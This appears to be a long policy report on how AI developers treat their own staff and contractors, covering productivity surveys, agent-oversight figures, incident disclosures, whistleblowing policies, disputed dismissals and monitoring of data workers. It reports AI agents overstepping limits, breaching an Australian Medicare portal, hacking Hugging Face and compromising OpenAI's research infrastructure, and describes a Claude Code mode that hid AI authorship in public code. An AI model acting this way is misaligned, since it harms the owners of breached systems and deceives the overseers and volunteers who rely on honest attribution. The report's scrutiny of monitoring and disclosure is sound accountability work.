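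The mix of tasks that staff delegate can greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose Larkfield's agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and never improve at either. In March, monitoring makes up 10% of delegated tasks, and the overall success rate is about 31%. By October, staff have learned what agents are good at, monitoring makes up 40%, and the rate is 47%. OpenAI's agents almost certainly did improve during 2026, but the headline figure is not enough to determine by how much.

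The same report valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure, and Udinmwen put the top researchers' use at up to $23,000. These figures are based on list prices, which an outside customer would pay.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to choose which colleagues to lose, so a careful reader might give the result little weight. The interviews are more useful because they include criticism that a marketing department would have cut, such as researchers' complaints about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement in research.

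### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (December 2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. They said 27% of their work with Claude, including small tools and extra experiments, would not have been done otherwise. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

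Half of the sample volunteered through Slack, and the other half came from direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts and people with complaints may both have been more likely to answer. The responses were not anonymous. Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first question of its *Claude at Work Survey* and for their teams in a later one, so an engineer who thought Claude was slowing the team down would have had to say so under their own name to the company that sells it.

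People are also bad at estimating their own productivity. Anthropic cites earlier METR research in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

To check the survey, Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, its coding assistant, from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21, while the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic concluded that Claude "requires less oversight", but the transcripts show only that people gave it less input. Whether it needed less depends on the quality of the resulting code, which the study did not measure.

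The interviews are candid, though. Several engineers feared losing the coding skills they need to check Claude's work, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". The study shows that Anthropic was willing to publish awkward remarks, but it is a less reliable guide to how its engineers work today because it is more than a year old and concerns much weaker models.

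Staff surveys matter more when a company uses them as evidence of safety. In the section of its February 2026 risk report on the risks of automated research, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

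Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts Anthropic's estimate that overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were about ten times larger than the one Anthropic observed. Redwood guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double progress. If Redwood is right, a fourfold gain would be close to the point that Anthropic considered remote, so an error in a staff survey could hide a real danger. Redwood also doubts that the gain was as large as fourfold, and wants companies to measure it credibly.

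### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers report how much of their research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. It published its own figures for all three. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises.

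Anthropic used Claude to estimate how much it depends on Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The Rundown AI warns against comparing Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 46%, since Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work and OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks.

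Of the figures developers have published, Anthropic's on oversight come closest to showing how much people check the work of AI agents. In August, its live monitoring system blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent actions, or about one in every 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which people review roughly the 50 most serious.

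That is one flagged transcript in 2,000. This may be a reasonable division of labour if the automated ranking is good, since most flags are presumably trivial. But if the ranking model underrates some kind of misbehaviour, no person will see the transcripts that would reveal the mistake. Readers can make this criticism because Anthropic published the number.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google and Microsoft have published research on their own engineers that is better in one respect than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because it used random assignment, which prevents AI enthusiasts from selecting themselves into the group that uses the tools. In 2024 Google researchers ran a randomised trial with 96 of the company's engineers and estimated that AI tools cut the time for a coding task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Microsoft took part in field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers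 at three companies, in which access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%.

These were one-off studies of coding tools that are now old, though, not regular reports on how the companies run. For everyday use at Google, outsiders have little beyond accounts such as the one in Business Report, which also mentions cash-flow management. At Meta, much of the public record comes from leaked memos about the keystroke programme and the automation of risk reviews. Meta confirmed parts of both, but only after reporters asked.

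### Monitoring, hiring and discipline

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports cover output, research speed and, more recently, the supervision of agents. They do not cover how the companies use AI to monitor, assess or discipline employees. A report on coding agents would not normally cover personnel matters, so the omission means little unless the information is also missing elsewhere.

Some of it exists elsewhere, such as in Anthropic's hiring guidance, which explains where recruiters use Claude. The productivity reports also include some information about monitoring, though apparently not intentionally. Anthropic had a model go through Slack messages and work records to measure automation, and OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used agents. An agent's transcript contains the instructions an employee gave it, so monitoring agents inevitably involves monitoring staff to some degree.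 Anthropic says it used a privacy-preserving tool for its 2025 study, and its rules for customers allow aggregated or anonymised analysis, so the research itself looks consistent with what it asks of others.

The companies still do not disclose whether managers can see individual figures, or whether anyone has lost a promotion or a job because of them. According to OpenAI's June report, the company's average recruiter generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex, but the report does not specify whether Codex writes job advertisements, ranks applicants or fixes spreadsheets. OpenAI's own rules for customers could require human review for ranking applicants, but would not for the other two tasks.

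The gap in disclosure does not contradict the companies' advice, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked other employers to publish statistics on monitoring or discipline. OpenAI wants a duty to report progress towards self-improving AI, and Anthropic's three measures concern research, agents and computing power. Anthropic does require customers to tell a worker when AI played a part in an assessment, but it is unknown whether Anthropic does the same for its own staff.

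Employees' privacy is a good reason to withhold individual cases, but not totals. Larkfield could report, without identifying anybody, that it searched staff messages 14 times last year and that two of the searches led to dismissals.

### Failures, and the Medicare portal

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Few companies in any industry volunteer a list like that, but most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months after they happened.

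In one of the incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

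The public can wait for a careful report, but the owner of a breached system needs to know quickly in order to fix the vulnerability and find out whether it was used for other intrusions. At least two months passed between the breach and the notice, though OpenAI's own delay began only when its staff discovered what the agent had done. If they discovered it in June, OpenAI left a government exposed all summer. If they found it in late August while going through old logs, the fault lies more with its monitoring than with its candour.

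The legal duty to notify is less clear than the moral one. Australia's data-breach scheme puts that duty mainly on whoever holds the data, which in this case was the party that did not know about the breach. California's 15-day reporting deadline probably would not have applied, because the law covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and any report would have gone to California anyway. In July, before the breach became public, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. It is unclear whether even that commitment would have covered a break-in at someone else's portal.

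OpenAI's September report calls transparency about specific incidents "necessary, but not sufficient". The company's own conduct partly matches that statement. It published and notified the government, but the notice came too late to be much use as a warning.

OpenAI disclosed more about another incident, in which its agents were involved in hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It published findings, and METR published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved. OpenAI also reported that it shut down a system it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

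OpenAI even published evidence that a later restriction had slowed its research less than outsiders might have assumed. In August it confined its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power devoted to Astra in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Publishing only the first figure would have made OpenAI's restraint look greater.

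### Hidden AI authorship in outside projects

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in a routine software release. Programmers who read it found a feature called "undercover mode", which applied when Anthropic's employees worked on public software projects. It instructed Claude to leave out internal code names, unreleased version numbers and any mention that an AI had helped. It also removed the line that normally credits Claude as a co-author.

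Anthropic acknowledged the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release, so the feature almost certainly existed. The code doesn't show how many contributions were made with it. According to comments in the code, the feature was meant to prevent leaks of internal information, which explains the ban on code names but hardly explains hiding the use of AI. The credit line can include a model's version, which might reveal an unreleased model, but Anthropic could have deleted the version and kept the word "Claude".

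Anthropic's White House commitment on marking AI-generated content covers audio and images, not code. Its usage policy requires businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to a chatbot, and forbids anyone to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". The rule on AI-assisted work is the most relevant to this case, but the current policy is newer than the leak, and the version in force in March may not have contained that rule.

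Anthropic has a decent defence. The employee who submits the code is responsible for it, and many programmers think an AI assistant needs no more credit than a spell-checker. Claude Code also lets customers switch off the line that credits it, so Anthropic did not give its staff an option that customers lack.

The defence works for a project that has no rule about AI. Some open-source projects, however, ban AI-written contributions or require contributors to declare them, because volunteers have to review the code and may want to read it differently if a model wrote it. An unlabelled AI-written contribution to one of these projects would have broken its rules. It is not known whether Anthropic's employees made any, and the volunteers would have had no label to alert them.

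## Employees' freedom to report and criticise

Outsiders usually learn about developers' workplace practices from staff, although a packaging error revealed Anthropic's undercover mode. Employees gave reporters the memos about Meta's keystroke recording, described Amazon's dashboards and leaked the documents on xAI's Project Skippy. If a developer ignored its own rule on human review when dismissing people, hardly anyone outside its personnel department would know. A company that can silence its staff can therefore break its other promises with much less risk of being found out.

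Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. Anthropic's outside evaluators now provide another way, but they cover only Anthropic, and the company can redact what they publish.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people raised concerns about AI anonymously through journalists. Six cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. The group worked from public reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them, so its count partly reflects which companies' employees talk to reporters.

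### From exit agreements to published policies

In a non-disparagement agreement, a worker promises not to criticise the company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, it can forbid true statements that reveal no secrets. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI required departing employees to sign one to keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign an agreement OpenAI required. That was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that it has since dropped the requirement.

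In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little protection because it covers reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. Companies now generally accept reports to boards and regulators, but whether staff may report to an outside expert organisation is still disputed.

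In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. That month, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators, which OpenAI denied. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, which is three pages long.

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to get the other developers to publish their whistleblowing policies too. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, argues that publishing does not hurt a developer competitively, because a whistleblowing policy describes procedures and contains no trade secrets. Anthropic published a partial policy that December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with acting without pressure from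 a regulator or a scandal. This is slightly generous, since SB 53, which California had adopted that September, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel. However, the law did not require Anthropic to publish its policy.

### Following a report through two policies

OpenAI replaced its short policy with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) updated its own policy internally in February and published the new version on 24 March. The new version has more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Some of the details about Anthropic below come from AIWI's reading of the December version, so they may be out of date.

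| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it; former employees only in the EU | Employees and board members; apparently research partners too |
| About what | Breaches of law or company policy; any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| To whom | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
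| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Deadlines | For misconduct, a reply in 2 working days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, none | None found |
| Appeal | None | None found |
| Retaliation | Forbidden; the company may check on the person 30 to 45 days after some cases close | Forbidden; no later check found |

An engineer might learn that a team skipped a test required by the company's safety framework so that a model could launch on time. Anthropic's published policy covers this case. At OpenAI, the engineer's report could follow either of two procedures, and it matters a lot which one applies.

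OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats an intentional violation of the company's AI policies as misconduct. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether someone broke a rule. But the policy also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's safety framework, as an AI safety concern. For such concerns, the Compliance team and specialists check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. Under the policy, this check is "not considered a formal investigation".

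If senior executives knew about the skipped test and approved it, the review could end there. Something similar may already have happened. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about two employees who had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the letter cites The New York Times as reporting that the executives defended quick testing as necessary to keep the releases on schedule. Months after that exchange, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the employees used the formal policy, but the procedure guarantees only that people with authority will hear a concern and make a decision, and the executives had done both.

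AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises OpenAI's new deadlines for replies and updates, but these appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. An employee who raises a safety concern anonymously will hear back when the review has finished, which could be after the model launches.

OpenAI says that it cannot see the metadata of anonymous reports and that it sends any questions for the reporter through the hotline. This gives technical protection to an engineer who reports a skipped test, but if only four people knew the test was skipped, managers could guess who reported it. Staff may also have heard reports that OpenAI uses a version of ChatGPT to search for leakers.

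Anthropic's published policy is narrower. The company told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy covers breaches of law and of other company rules, but that policy is not public. An engineer who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy itself is too weak has no violation to report, but could use a general forum that Anthropic lists for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic also lists an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services.

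The officer who receives the reports also has a conflict of interest, because that officer is the executive responsible for the framework. OpenAI has a similar problem. Its policy gives Compliance a central role but, AIWI notes, does not show how independent that team is of Legal, HR or the executives.

OpenAI's policy is broader and has stronger deadlines for misconduct cases. Anthropic's gives stronger protection for reports to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's policy protects people who report AI risks to external safety bodies or report that the company deceived evaluators or regulators. At OpenAI, the institute found no protection for reports to external safety bodies and very little for reports of deception.

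Outside the EU, OpenAI's policy protects reports to authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, but not to journalists or campaign groups. According to an appendix for EU staff, the law may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when earlier reports led to no action. In the Institute's survey, OpenAI chose the answer that its policy fully protects disclosure to external parties (the question's examples included journalists and civil-society groups). OpenAI's added note, which mentions only government agencies, describes the policy more accurately.

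### The AI Safety Index scores

The Future of Life Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards for whistleblowing systems and added some about AI. It gave a zero where it found no information.

| Category | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8 items) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
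| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance of the system (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific provisions (4) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy expressly offers it. With full marks on that item, OpenAI would have scored 5.6. Google received a 10 on all four AI-specific items but a 9 for the category. A recalculation from the individual items puts Google first with 5.8.

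Google's score also rests on weaker evidence. The company has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but its full whistleblowing policy is not public. The Institute relied on Google's answers to an earlier survey, because this year Google answered "No changes since last year". It gave Google a 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. Few employers promise this, and outsiders cannot read Google's promise. AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three. The two assessments used different evidence, but the difference between their results is a good reason to want the full policy made public.

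xAI's score also uses an older survey. Meta's policy is available to its staff but not to the public, and the company says it is developing a further procedure for AI risks.

Every company scored zero on measuring whether its whistleblowing system works. The Institute wanted regular figures on matters such as outcomes, retaliation and the satisfaction of those who report. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and to have it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI called a first among leading AI developers. But it has not committed to publishing regular results. Publishing annual whistleblowing statistics is quite common among large companies elsewhere, and the Institute names Microsoft, which it did not score, as one that does so. There is no comparable assessment of Amazon's policy.

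Even simple figures would help show when departures need investigating. If 20 Larkfield employees report concerns under their own names and eight of them leave within a year, while the company normally loses one employee in ten a year, either something is pushing them out or people tend to report when they already want to leave. Exit interviews could help determine which.

Employees have some reason to be wary of internal channels. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. The share would be high even if internal reports rarely led to punishment, because most whistleblowers report internally first and an employer can hardly punish someone it does not know about. Respondents to AIWI's survey of AI insiders worried about retaliation milder than dismissal.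 One expected "subtle, indirect consequences", which employees can rarely prove, even if a policy forbids them.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, accepted a $780,000 payout. In 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Mark Zuckerberg and other executives of cruelty and describes alleged efforts to win favour with Chinese officials.

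Meta took its dispute with a former employee to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and obtained an emergency order that bars her from promoting her book or criticising the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, writes that she signed the clause that forbids such criticism when she joined. Meta's statement ties the clause to her severance payment. That account is more favourable to the company because in it she was paid for her silence.

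In June 2026 she sued to have the order lifted and the severance agreement cancelled, arguing that she had signed under duress. *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) reports her claim that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach. At that rate, sixteen breaches would cost her more than the whole payout. She also alleges in the lawsuit that Meta's representatives attended her public appearances and photographed her, and that the company objected when she sat silently on a festival panel with some of its critics.

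Meta replied that she was using the legal process to sell books, and that her memoir was "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims". The company said an arbitrator had ruled that the book broke the agreement, though Law360 describes that decision as preliminary. At a hearing in August, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money.

That is a serious argument, since people should generally keep bargains they were paid for, but it applies whether or not the book is true. If Meta thinks the book is false, it could sue for defamation, and Wynn-Williams could defend herself by proving that what she wrote was true. Truth is not a defence under a non-disparagement agreement, so the agreement protects Meta from accurate criticism as well as from lies.

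The case does not show that Meta broke its own rules on AI. The memoir is mainly about a social network, and Meta never promised not to enforce such agreements. Meta also has not silenced Wynn-Williams completely, since she testified before a Senate subcommittee. But the Future of Life Institute gave Meta a zero on whether it states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports, and argued that enforcing her agreement undermines an otherwise reasonable policy. An AI researcher who is offered severance on leaving Meta can see from her case what might happen if they break the agreement. In a November essay in The Guardian, Wynn-Williams wrote that she is scared and that she rehearses sentences before saying them.

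### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI and Google

In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she was fired within weeks of objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious but not strong evidence of retaliation, because a safety executive's job is to raise objections, so a dismissal for almost any reason would come soon after one.

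A larger dispute began at the end of September, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

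Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting and do not show that anyone leaked anything. But the setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Koch, who wrote the article with two co-authors, founded AIWI, so it is an advocate's account. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, OpenAI objected at least partly to the contact itself.

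The firings looked especially bad because OpenAI had just endorsed outside scrutiny. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two days before the firings, its president had signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

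OpenAI can reasonably distinguish between access that it arranges and information that an employee chooses to pass on, because a contracted evaluator has agreed on what it may see and how it will protect that information. This defence is stronger when the official access is generous. After the Hugging Face hack, METR and Redwood Research had six days, and critics said that METR got too little time and access. An employee who thought the evaluators were missing something important would have had to persuade OpenAI to tell them.

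Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups, and that there probably should not be one. OpenAI's policy does not protect them either, apart from limited exceptions in the EU. So if the researchers did what OpenAI alleges, the company may not have broken its written promise by firing them. It is not known whether the firings were retaliation, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or with whom. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which an attacker could use. The House Democrats asked for an explanation by 13 November.

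An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired anyone for expressing opinions. In another case, Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee, claimed that Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A judge dismissed all three of her claims, including the one about whistleblowing. Her case did not involve AI, but it shows that an allegation of retaliation can fail once a court examines the evidence.

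The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers left both Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings in February 2026. The warnings from those who left Anthropic are consistent with its promise not to buy departing employees' silence, but they do not establish how the company treats critics who stay. The absence of reported retaliation could reflect either fair treatment or disputes that nobody has made public.

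### Where legitimate secrecy ends

AI developers have good reasons for confidentiality besides the risk of stolen model weights. A competitor could copy a training method from a single document, and staff need to be able to discuss half-formed ideas and personal matters without leaks to the press. Transformer notes that executives fear giving employees free rein to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. If every employee could decide alone which secrets the public needed, outside partners could not safely share confidential information with the company.

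These reasons apply to particular information, and an employee can often report a problem without revealing it. Suppose a Larkfield engineer tells an outside safety group that the company launched a model without a test it had publicly promised. The group learns that Larkfield broke a promise, but nothing that would help a rival build a model. If the engineer also sends the test's code and a map of Larkfield's servers, the company could fairly discipline the engineer for sending them, provided it did not use them as an excuse to punish the engineer for the warning.

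It is harder to decide what employees should be free to disclose when the evidence is itself a secret. An outside group might reasonably doubt the engineer without seeing the test results, which might reveal how capable the model is. It is better to report such cases to a regulator, which can demand more documents and has legal duties to protect them. Confidentiality should not stop an employee from doing so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies protect such reports, and OpenAI does not require staff to tell the company first.

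The developers have been less accommodating in politics. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, includes such protections but sets a higher threshold for what staff may disclose than the vetoed SB 1047 would have. The lobbying does not necessarily contradict the companies' policies, since a company can favour protection in general and still object to a badly drafted clause. However, trade secrets are a weak reason to oppose protection for reports made only to a regulator.

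Criticism that reveals no confidential information needs no such exception. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now has non-disparagement clauses only where it and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other. This is a large improvement on 2024, when OpenAI tied such clauses to equity that people had already earned. A mutual agreement can be a fair way to end a personal quarrel, but if the quarrel was about a safety problem, the agreement still keeps the public from hearing about it. An explicit exception for safety concerns would solve that without exposing technical secrets.

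At least one AI company has tried to stop even discussion of whistleblowing policies. When AIWI campaigned for such policies to be published and asked the company's employees whether they supported internal reporting channels, the company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered the company help before and after the campaign began. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, so the letter cannot be attributed to a particular developer.

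## Contract workers who train and test the models

The developers' whistleblowing policies mostly protect their own employees, but the data workers who help train and test the models are usually contractors or employees of another company. These workers write sample answers, label images and judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Some can't take a complaint to the developer because nobody has told them which developer they are working for.

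The work ranges from simple to highly skilled. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes workers in Asia and Africa on short-term contracts or "micro-contracts", many without written terms. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) puts average pay in Brazil at less than $2 an hour. The better-paid jobs attract laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

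### How the supply chain works

Suppose Larkfield wants chemists to grade 10,000 of its model's answers. It signs a contract with a supplier of data work. The supplier uses an online platform, which advertises the project under a code name, tests applicants, assigns tasks, tracks hours and pays the chemists. They sign a non-disclosure agreement with the platform and may never hear Larkfield's name. Some chains are shorter. Mercor, an American company, is both supplier and platform, and GlobalLogic, which supplies Google, employs its workers itself.

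SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an investigation by a Dutch nonprofit, linked Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia to at least 30 such intermediaries. Amazon used 18 of them, Dias reports, and at one data-work firm a single large customer accounted for 48% of profits. A customer that important can demand changes but can also move its business elsewhere. Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Scale AI, one of those suppliers, said its platforms offer flexible work to people who choose their own hours.

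A rule that protects employees may not cover contractors, because different documents govern the two groups. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns refers staff to employee handbooks and suppliers to a separate supplier code. If Larkfield promises its employees that a person will review every dismissal, the chemists get the same protection only if Larkfield's contract with the supplier requires it and the supplier's contract with the platform does too. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* notes that subcontracted workers often have no clear way to report unfair treatment.

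### What the developers ask of their suppliers

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, has published guidelines for buying data work. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, helped write them and adopted them across its organisation. An internal Human Data Review Group applies them to proposed projects, according to the partnership's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. It is unclear whether any other large developer has done the same.

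Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources* lists the five guidelines. Developers should pay above the local living wage, run a pilot first, choose suitable workers, give them checked instructions or training, and set up regular communication. None of the five mentions monitoring or automated decisions, so a project could satisfy them all while using software to record every worker's screen and drop the slowest tenth each week.

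OpenAI (2026) goes further in the Supplier Code of Conduct it updated on 15 October, which includes a section on "human data" services such as labelling and model evaluation. Any surveillance or "algorithmic management" (software that assigns, paces or judges work) must be "lawful, disclosed, proportionate, and consistent with worker dignity". Suppliers may not use these tools to discourage breaks, retaliate or withhold pay they legally owe. They must also warn applicants about disturbing material and let workers decline psychologically unsafe tasks. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in Kenya labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama, for less than $2 an hour.

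Google's March 2025 supplier code has much less on the subject. It forbids suppliers to "act arbitrarily to interfere with a worker's right to privacy" and does not mention automated decisions about workers. A supplier that records workers' screens could argue that it has a reason to do so and is therefore not acting arbitrarily.

Anthropic's standards are harder to assess because they are in procurement contracts that outsiders cannot read. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards*, Anthropic says that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe practices. The platforms must follow "crowd worker wellness standards", which may be stricter than OpenAI's code or may not cover monitoring at all.

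### Interviews, time tracking and removal at Mercor

Mercor finds experts for AI developers and has more than 30,000 contractors. Meta, a customer, paused its work with Mercor in 2026, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, links Mercor's growth to demand from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though confirmation from those developers would be better evidence.

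According to *Mercor*, a company profile on the job site Simplify, an applicant uploads a CV and then does a 20-minute video interview with an AI system. A language model turns the results into a profile of the applicant, and Mercor's own model ranks candidates by qualifications and predicted performance. This lets people without connections get an interview at any hour, and every applicant can be asked comparable questions. But if the system mishears an applicant with a strong accent and ranks them low, nobody will notice unless someone watches the interview. Mercor has not made public how often a person there checks.

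Mercor uses Insightful, a commercial monitoring program, to track the time of contractors who get work. According to Insightful's *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling*, a case study written to sell the product, the software compares activity with patterns that Mercor's engineers have approved and looks for signs of faked work, such as a device that keeps the mouse moving. When someone's activity departs from the norm, the software sends a "red flag" to Mercor's operations and compliance teams, and Mercor can automate the response. Mercor also uses the data for billing, and one of its executives called it the core source of truth for decisions on payment and compliance.

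Mercor has good reasons to check hours. It pays people it may never meet by the hour for work done at home, and a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answers can spoil the data as well as overcharge. Dias found that some Brazilians checking facts for Meta through the platform Appen turned to ChatGPT under pressure to assess 40 posts an hour, for $3.50. Her example suggests that monitoring will not fix bad data if the cause is too little time. Appen and Meta declined to answer her questions about the work.

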